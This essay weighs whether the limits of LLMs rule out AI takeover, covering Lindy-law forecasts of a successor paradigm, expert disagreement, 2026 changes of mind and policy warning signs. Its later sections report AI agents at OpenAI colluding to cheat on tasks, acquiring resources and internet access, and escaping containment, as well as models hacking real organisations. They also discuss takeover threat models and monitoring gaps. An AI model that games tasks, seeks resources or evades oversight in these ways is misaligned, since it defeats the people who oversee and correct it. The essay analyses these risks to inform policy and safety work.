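The physicist Carlton Caves criticised a similar rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had applied to subjects ranging from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves (2008) points out in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the rule gives a 60-year-old an even chance of living to 120. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. For each of the six oldest, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

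The rule fails for dogs because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. Caves showed that the rule makes sense for something of known age only if nothing else suggests a typical lifetime, in which case it gives the best estimate available. AI paradigms come closer to meeting that condition than dogs do. People know something about how fast companies build data centres and how many researchers they employ, but nobody has a record of hundreds of paradigms that would show how long one usually lasts. Alexander's estimate is therefore defensible as a starting point for people who have no better model, which is how he presents it.

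The starting date makes a large difference, as the table shows. Alexander chose dates that match what critics say is wrong with LLMs, which is reasonable, but his list is more detailed for recent years. It has nothing between 1967 and 2010, even though researchers popularised backpropagation, the method of working out how each weight in a network should change, in the 1980s. A critic could equally say that chain of thought was a minor improvement and that nothing fundamental has happened since 1967.

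Each estimate also depends on a single number, the paradigm's age. In 2009, when the multi-layer perceptron was 42 years old, the formula would have given only a 2 per cent chance of a comparable advance within a year, but by Alexander's dating, modern deep learning arrived in 2010. In 2018, the formula would have given an even chance that something would overtake the one-year-old transformer by 2019, and nothing did. Such misses do not refute a rule that gives only probabilities, but they show that a paradigm's age is a poor guide to when the next one will arrive.

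Even the wording of the law matters. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, defines it in terms of the average: the expected further life of a thing is proportional to its age. Alexander's formula has no finite average, because it makes extremely long lifetimes too likely. If the average further life must equal the present age, the chance of a successor within t years becomes

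$$P=1-\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^2$$

For the transformer, this gives a 25 per cent chance within 1.4 years and a 50 per cent chance within 3.7 years. The two versions of the same law differ by a factor of more than two, and the only fact about AI that either uses is a date.

A more serious problem is that the calculation accounts for how important the next discovery would be, but not for what it would improve. A discovery as important as the transformer might make models ten times cheaper and leave them just as bad at planning against opponents. If only half of such discoveries would supply what LLMs lack, the 25 per cent chance falls to about 12 per cent. It falls further if LLMs lack several things that each need a separate discovery.

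Sometimes no new paradigm arrives. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander himself gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. He attributes this to a lack of economic and political will to build anything faster. AI has plenty of investors at present, though some might leave if LLMs stopped improving.

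### Harder ideas, more researchers

Each new idea might also be harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI will increasingly help with the research, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

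"Upper bound" is too strong a term for such an uncertain estimate. The number of researchers also matters less than the number looking for alternatives, and Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. But this helps his case, because if few people have been looking, nine years without a replacement for the transformer is only weak evidence that one is hard to find.

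He expects the companies to change course quickly if progress stalls. After a few months of confusion, they would try the proposals they already had until one worked, and progress would resume where LLMs had left off. It is plausible that they would switch, given how much money would be at stake, but a delay of only a few months is plausible only if one of the existing proposals happens to work. LeCun and Sutton have promoted their alternatives for years, and neither has produced a system that rivals LLMs in general ability.

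### Computing power that already exists

After its discovery, a new paradigm would still have to be developed into a dangerous system. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT five years later. Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a successor to the transformer could skip this stage because the data centres already exist.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a new method first works with a thousandth of the computing power used for a leading LLM. If its developers had to wait for new equipment and could quadruple their computing power each year, they would need about five years to catch up, since 4⁵ is 1,024. A company that already owned the equipment could reassign it to the new method within weeks.

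Equipment was only one of the delays, however. Developers also had to learn how to keep large training runs stable, what data to use, and how to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Only some of this knowledge would carry over to a new method. Existing chips might not suit it either, because they are best at the parallel processing that transformers use. A method that had to process its experience in strict order would gain much less from a large data centre. Existing computing power would probably shorten a successor's development from several years to one or two, but going from a first demonstration to a world-leading system within weeks would need a method that fits the equipment almost perfectly.

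### Byrnes and the sudden successor

Byrnes expects something close to that jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that LLMs will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever developers add to them. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks superintelligence will come from a different algorithm, more like the one in the human brain, and that its arrival will be far more dangerous than anything LLMs do.

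Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a nearly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, built from instructions that fit in a small genome. Human brains have changed little since people lived on the savannah, yet people have learned to farm, do science and build rockets. People also get better at operating a new remote-controlled robot after a few hours of practice, without an engineer redesigning their brains. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered and that LLMs do not have.

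Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He also expects very little warning. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games without studying human play. It would attract little attention until it could do something LLMs could not, and by then its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes thinks that getting from that point to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time, and perhaps almost none of either.

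Greenblatt, who also disputed Patel's view of continual learning, disagrees in a comment under the essay. He argues that a worse version of any new method will come first, and that it will first work on very large clusters of chips. Developers could combine it with LLMs and train it partly by imitation, which would make progress more gradual. He adds that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, but building them took years of research. Programs for chess and Go also took many years to improve from ordinary players' level to champions'.

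Another commenter argues that evolution works by small steps, so if each step towards the human brain had to be useful by itself, partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. Byrnes replies that a partial version would probably do nothing that LLMs cannot already do, so it would not impress anyone until it was nearly complete. This is a good reply if developers build the new system separately, but a weaker one if they can add its parts to an LLM one at a time.

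The brain proves that some physical system can learn more than an LLM from less experience, but not that the method is simple or that anyone is close to finding it. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century and, as Byrnes says, still have dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do. His figure for computing power comes from his own views about how the brain works, which he does not defend in the essay. His forecast is "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, and he adds that nobody knows.

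Even Greenblatt does not rule out a sudden advance. He gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that a less extreme surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress, will happen before AI can fully automate AI research.

### Ruthenis and the wrong evidence

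Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2023 that studying LLMs reveals almost nothing about the AI that people had long feared. They feared systems that could model the world, make hidden plans and outwit opponents as people do. If LLMs don't do these things, Ruthenis reasoned, that shows only that they are a different kind of system.

On this view, LLMs are safe for the same reason that they are limited. Ruthenis thought that developers could make them a thousand times larger without danger, but that such models would not make great discoveries on their own. Companies want systems that can make such discoveries, so they will look for a way past the limit, and the change that removes it will also remove the safety. Engineers who had correctly concluded that their LLMs were safe could add a seemingly small improvement, keep calling the result an LLM and never repeat the safety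 analysis.

Greenblatt objected that AI might become useful before it becomes dangerous. A system might automate most research while doing all its serious reasoning in a written chain of thought that people could read. He thought there was about a 15 per cent chance that AI able to automate research could not do complex planning without writing it down. Others in the discussion thought this much more likely. Greenblatt also thought that researchers could learn a lot about later models from carefully designed experiments on current ones, and Ruthenis conceded that "nearly no data" was an overstatement.

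In 2026, LLMs contributed original ideas to famous mathematical problems and broke into real companies, which counts against Ruthenis's account of them. Ruthenis could reply that these were no longer the LLMs of 2023, because reinforcement learning had changed how developers train them. That reply would fit the warning about small changes, since great ability and alarming behaviour appeared within months of each other in systems that everybody still called LLMs. But it would also mean that the dangerous step might not require a new paradigm.

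Ruthenis's warning applies to reassuring evidence about LLMs as well as to worrying evidence. If a successor works differently, evidence that LLMs are usually helpful, or that they plan poorly, is of little use in predicting its behavior.

### LLMs as a way to find their successor

LLMs could help people invent a system capable of takeover even if they are not capable of it themselves. Byrnes doubts that they will contribute much, and expects them to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. He adds that he would not much care if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after the new paradigm is discovered, whoever discovers it.

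One of his examples now counts against him. He used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, since nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, although the proof might be short. Claude and Alpöge proved it 17 months later. Their proof is enormous, so it does not illustrate hidden simplicity, though a shorter one may exist. Claude also proposed one of the central steps, which no search engine or programming library could have done.

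Lean can certify a mathematical proof, but the only way to test a new learning algorithm is to train something with it. Small tests take little compute and a program can score them, so LLM agents could run thousands. But the results may mislead, because many methods that work on a small network fail on a large one. Somebody also has to decide which ideas to test on a large network, and current models are weak at this judgement. They already do a substantial part of the research at some companies, but mostly on improving LLMs. The most likely arrangement is an expert guiding an LLM, as with the Riemann proof.

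Even this could shorten the wait considerably. If AI doubled the speed of the search from now on, t years would count as 2t in Alexander's formula:

$$P=\frac{2t}{T+2t}$$

There would then be a 25 per cent chance of a successor to the transformer within a year and a half, instead of three years. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up the search for new paradigms, but the effect is probably smaller than for routine programming.

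### What follows for policy

How soon a new paradigm might arrive matters a great deal for what governments should do, though it does not affect the claim that LLMs themselves will never be capable of takeover. By Alexander's formula, the chance of a discovery as important as deep learning within ten years is 10/26, or 38 per cent. If only half of such discoveries would supply the missing abilities, the chance is still about 19 per cent. This estimate is rough because the formula is crude, and a system that could take over would not necessarily do so. But anyone who wants to treat the danger as remote needs a reason other than the limits of LLMs to think the true figure is far lower.

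Even a long wait for a new paradigm would not justify doing nothing. Byrnes points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement, infrastructure and climate change. Safety research on an unfamiliar kind of AI could also take many years.

The right preparations depend heavily on whether a successor to LLMs would arrive gradually. If Greenblatt is right that it would first work on huge clusters, governments could find it by monitoring large data centres, and Baum's plan of watching for dangerous abilities could give them time to act. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, so monitoring data centres would help only slightly, and most of the useful work would have to happen before the method looked important. Under either view, governments that tested only LLMs could miss a dangerous successor.

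## How much weight the argument bears when experts disagree

Experts disagree about premise 2 of the argument from limits, which says that deep learning cannot supply an ability a takeover requires. The premise is a judgement about a young technology. Baum doubted the scaling hypothesis but could not rule it out, and he advised against relying heavily on any one expert's opinion, including his own.

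### Forty limitations and five disagreements

Baum's main evidence of the division is an interview study that Carla Zoe Cremer published in 2021. Cremer spoke to 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, for half an hour to an hour each. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others included philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists and neuroscientists. Cremer asked what might stop deep learning from producing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning software that matches average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for paid work. (Baum attributes a more demanding definition to Cremer, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Cremer had quoted that one from an earlier survey and did not use it.)

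The experts named 40 limitations. Some were specific, such as the tendency of networks to misclassify slightly altered images, and others were as broad as the lack of conscious perception. Optimists thought that more data and computing power would remove many of these limitations, or that intelligence did not require the missing abilities. Pessimists thought that essential ideas had yet to be discovered. Cremer found five questions that both sides raised in support of opposite conclusions.

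| Source of disagreement | The open question in 2019–20 | What has changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do neural networks form abstract ideas effectively? | Researchers have found internal boards and maps in networks, some of them faulty. |
| Generalisation | Is their success on new examples a reason for optimism? | Models solve new problems well where they can check the answer, and less reliably elsewhere. |
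| Causal models | Can deep learning build compact models of what causes what, and does it need to? | This has moved least. One network predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity. |
| Emergence of planning | Will complex enough training environments produce long-range planning? | This has moved furthest. Agents finish about half of week-long software tasks. |
| Intervention | Does deep learning need to learn by acting in the real world, and can it? | Agents learn by acting in software during training, but real-world practice is scarce. |

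The change in planning matters most for takeover, though long plans against alert opponents remain untested. Other limitations on the list of 40 stopped applying sooner. One was an insufficient ability to construct and parse grammatical sentences, which few people would now call a limitation of LLMs.

Cremer did not try to count the experts on each side. Cremer chose interviewees for the variety of their arguments, mostly from London, Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area, and one person did all the interviewing and sorting. Cremer warned that the study could not show how many of the limitations were real or how fundamental they were. Several overlapped, and the experts did not agree on what counted as deep learning, so the total of forty limitations does not establish how many separate obstacles there are. The interviews ended before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so they do not include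 these experts' views on modern LLMs.

### What the 2025 survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce artificial general intelligence was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

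The question behind this figure was only about scaling up current approaches, which include more than language models. A researcher could consistently answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new training method to produce general intelligence within two years. The question was also not about takeover, which may not require general intelligence. Yet the figure is often taken to show that the field sides with the critics of LLMs, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

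The 76 per cent figure may not reflect the views of all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). Those who chose general intelligence may have held stronger views about it than the rest.

Many of the doubters probably expected a combination of methods to work. On the questions about reasoning, 62 per cent estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This supports Marcus's view of deep learning but offers little support for premise 5, that nothing else will soon supply what LLMs lack, because companies are already building such combinations.

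The 24 researchers who wrote the report found serious weaknesses, including, according to The Decoder, poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously, gaps in causal reasoning and no structured memory for past events. However, according to the chapter on embodied AI, there are so far "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance. The survey is good evidence that in early 2025 most of the researchers who answered did not expect size alone to be enough, but much weaker evidence that deep learning has permanent limits.

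### Predictions that came due

Another way to weigh the two sides is by their past predictions. Marcus wrote in 2012 that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines", because it had no obvious way to draw logical inferences or represent causes. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he listed ten limitations and argued that the field might be about to hit a wall. In 2022, he stood by his 2012 claim in Nautilus.

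On the other side, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* complains that AI companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away" to attract investment. It cites a January 2025 essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed confidence that OpenAI knew how to build general intelligence. For that year, though, he predicted more modestly that AI agents might "join the workforce". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* says Google's co-founder Sergey Brin went further, suggesting that general intelligence would arrive before 2030.

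| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | Wrong |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so medical schools should stop training them | Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later |
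| 2018 | Marcus | Deep learning may be about to hit a wall | GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 |
| March 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
| January 2025 | Altman | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Largely right for programming |
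| May 2025 | Brin | General intelligence will arrive before 2030 | Still open |

The critics described weaknesses better than they predicted progress. Several problems that Marcus listed in 2018 remain, such as the need for enormous amounts of data and the difficulty of trusting the results. But he was wrong to infer that they would soon stop progress. His 2012 claim has lasted partly because it is hard to refute. If a system succeeds with the help of a proof checker or a calculator, he can say that deep learning was only part of it.

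The optimists often got the direction right and the date wrong, in Simon's case by decades. Any such list is also unfair to both sides, because people remember the most striking failures. Surveys avoid this problem by including ordinary researchers as well as famous ones. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by 2061. A 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 researchers, which the ITU report cites, put the 50 per cent date at 2047. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 24 in seven years. The field had evidently moved faster than researchers as a group expected, although this does not show that their new date is right.

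### Changes of mind in 2026

Some of the most notable changes of mind came after the break-ins and mathematical results of 2026. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and his 2019 essay was one of Baum's sources for the gradual scenario. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

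In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His reasons were that AI's abilities were growing quickly and that it remained difficult to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argued that once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI, each improvement will produce more and better automated researchers, which could speed up progress further. He thought full automation could take from several months to several years.

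In November, Paul Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026). If both figures rest on the same assumptions, which they may not, they imply roughly a 30 per cent chance that AI capable of taking over would do so.

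Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued in 2025 that LLMs' inability to learn on the job would hold them back, changed his mind the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

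Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was proving theorems but showed little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which training method works. Much of their progress comes from persistently trying combinations of existing ideas, which current models do well.

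Patel also cites the companies' own figures. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the 10 per cent of researchers who used AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth to more than $7,000 worth over the summer. These figures show that researchers are handing far more work to AI, but spending on agents doesn't measure how much that work achieves.

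Patel has concluded that LLMs may be able to automate AI research, but not that they learn as people do. His change of mind is therefore more relevant to whether the limits matter (premise 1) than to whether they exist.

The mathematician Olle Häggström also expects major changes sooner, but in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) he gives Christiano's interview as one of his reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people were revising their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Forecasts made in response to the same report, and to one another, are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

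In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts less, shortening them only slightly in August. They try to predict when a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Their earlier method extended METR's trend in task length, but they did not know what task length would correspond to that point, or whether any would. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds programmers up. For example, if AI makes programmers 50 per cent faster and this gain doubles every six months, the gain will be 200 per cent after a year, so they will work three times as fast as they would without AI. This method avoids guessing a task length, but somebody must still decide how large a speed-up would make human programmers dispensable.

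The AI researcher Ege Erdil still expects a long wait for full automation, with a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. But both think the chance is high enough that society needs a serious plan. Erdil is a sceptic only compared with others in this debate, since people in almost any other field would be alarmed by a one-in-five chance of such a change within about two years.

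Baum found it plausible that developers encourage fear of takeover to make their products seem more advanced, but he noted that corporations more often play down their products' risks to protect their reputations and avoid regulation. Christiano's statement fits neither pattern well, because he joined OpenAI's board while saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

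### Why a probable argument may not settle policy

Suppose a reader has weighed all this and is 80 per cent confident that the claimed limits are real and will last. Suppose also that the risk of takeover catastrophe is 1 per cent if the limits hold, perhaps because of a successor to LLMs, and 10 per cent if they do not. These numbers are invented. The total risk is

$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 10\%=0.8\%+2.0\%=2.8\%$$

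So 2.0 of the 2.8 percentage points come from the case in which the argument is wrong, even though the reader thinks that case unlikely. Other guesses give different totals:

| Confidence in the limits | Risk if they hold | Risk if they do not | Total risk | Part from the argument being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.08% | 2.0 points |
| 95% | 1% | 10% | 1.45% | 0.5 points |
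| 80% | 1% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.4 points |

In the second row, the risk with the limits in place is ten times lower, but the total falls by only about a quarter. A more reassuring conclusion helps little if the reader is no surer that the argument behind it is sound. Baum, citing Toby Ord and colleagues, similarly says that an extreme risk can be worth studying even if experts agree that it is minimal, because they might be mistaken. One of Cremer's more optimistic interviewees likewise said that anyone who gave machine intelligence a 0.1 per cent chance within ten years was too sure of their own picture of the world.

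A strong objection is that these numbers are guesses. Changing the estimated risk without the limits from 10 per cent to 2 per cent cuts the total by more than half, and no data show which figure is closer. Baum is wary of asking experts for the numbers, because there may be nobody with real expertise in the probability that LLMs will cause a catastrophe. That caution applies equally to Christiano's 10 per cent and a critic's confident zero. The method could also be abused, since every argument that something is safe has some chance of being wrong. It should carry weight only where there is independent reason to take the danger seriously, and the break-ins of 2026 provide such a reason here.

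Precautions can create dangers too, such as the risk of nuclear war that Baum saw in a moratorium backed by air strikes. If such a policy halved the 2.8 per cent risk but added 2 percentage points to the chance of an equally terrible war, it would do more harm than good, because it would remove only 1.4 points of danger. A rule requiring companies to promptly report break-ins by their AI agents would carry no comparable danger, so it could be worthwhile even if the risk of takeover were far below 1 per cent.

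Baum therefore favours measures that would work reasonably well whichever experts turn out to be right. His main example is strong institutions for overseeing AI, in governments and in companies, because they would also help with problems such as misinformation and bias. The calculation supports such policies much better than it supports any particular drastic one.

### What would count as a warning sign

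Watching for warning signs, as Baum proposes, is a way to act without first settling the dispute. The signs include growth in the abilities a takeover may require, milestones in deep learning, and attempts by AI systems to acquire power. Monitoring is a small burden compared with halting research, and its findings could show whether stronger measures are justified. Governments would have to act on the signs before a takeover, because they might be unable to act afterwards.

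People can easily explain away a warning sign once it has appeared. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago many computer scientists, himself included, dismissed the idea that AI might suddenly take over the world, saying there would be plenty of warning first. Their examples included AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson objects to people who respond by naming some new feat that would really worry them. The sceptics were right that warnings would come first, but their argument also committed them to reconsidering when the warnings came, and warnings are useful only if people do reconsider.

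One remedy is to agree on the signs in advance. Cremer suggested something similar for research, with pessimists setting tasks that would make them more optimistic about deep learning and optimists trying to build systems that could do them. For takeover, the gaps that remain in current systems suggest what to look for:

- AI leads most of the research at a major developer, by a measure that outsiders can check.
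- A model keeps its access to an organisation's computers for weeks while the staff try to remove it.
- A model obtains its own computing power and runs copies of itself there without human help.
- A model carries out a plan lasting months against people who are trying to stop it.

Some of Baum's original signs have appeared. Claude's 26 per cent share of Anthropic's research is well short of the majority that would have alarmed him, but it is growing fast. Models have also hacked real organisations without a person directing each step. Attempts to gain resources are harder to judge, because an agent that gathers resources to pass a test is practising one step of a takeover without trying to take over. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that groups of OpenAI's agents worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources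 and internet access.

The same account shows a weakness in any plan that relies on monitoring. It says the agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were soon on the internet, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August how serious it had been. Two months is a long delay if abilities double in less than four months. Governments that wanted to act on warning signs would need inspectors inside the companies, or at least a law requiring companies to report incidents within days, and would need to decide beforehand who could order a halt.

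Baum wrote in 2024 that more aggressive measures may be unwarranted "unless and until such signs emerge". Some have since emerged, so his advice no longer supports treating takeover as a minor concern when regulating current systems. It still counts against air strikes, because the danger of nuclear war does not depend on what LLMs can do.
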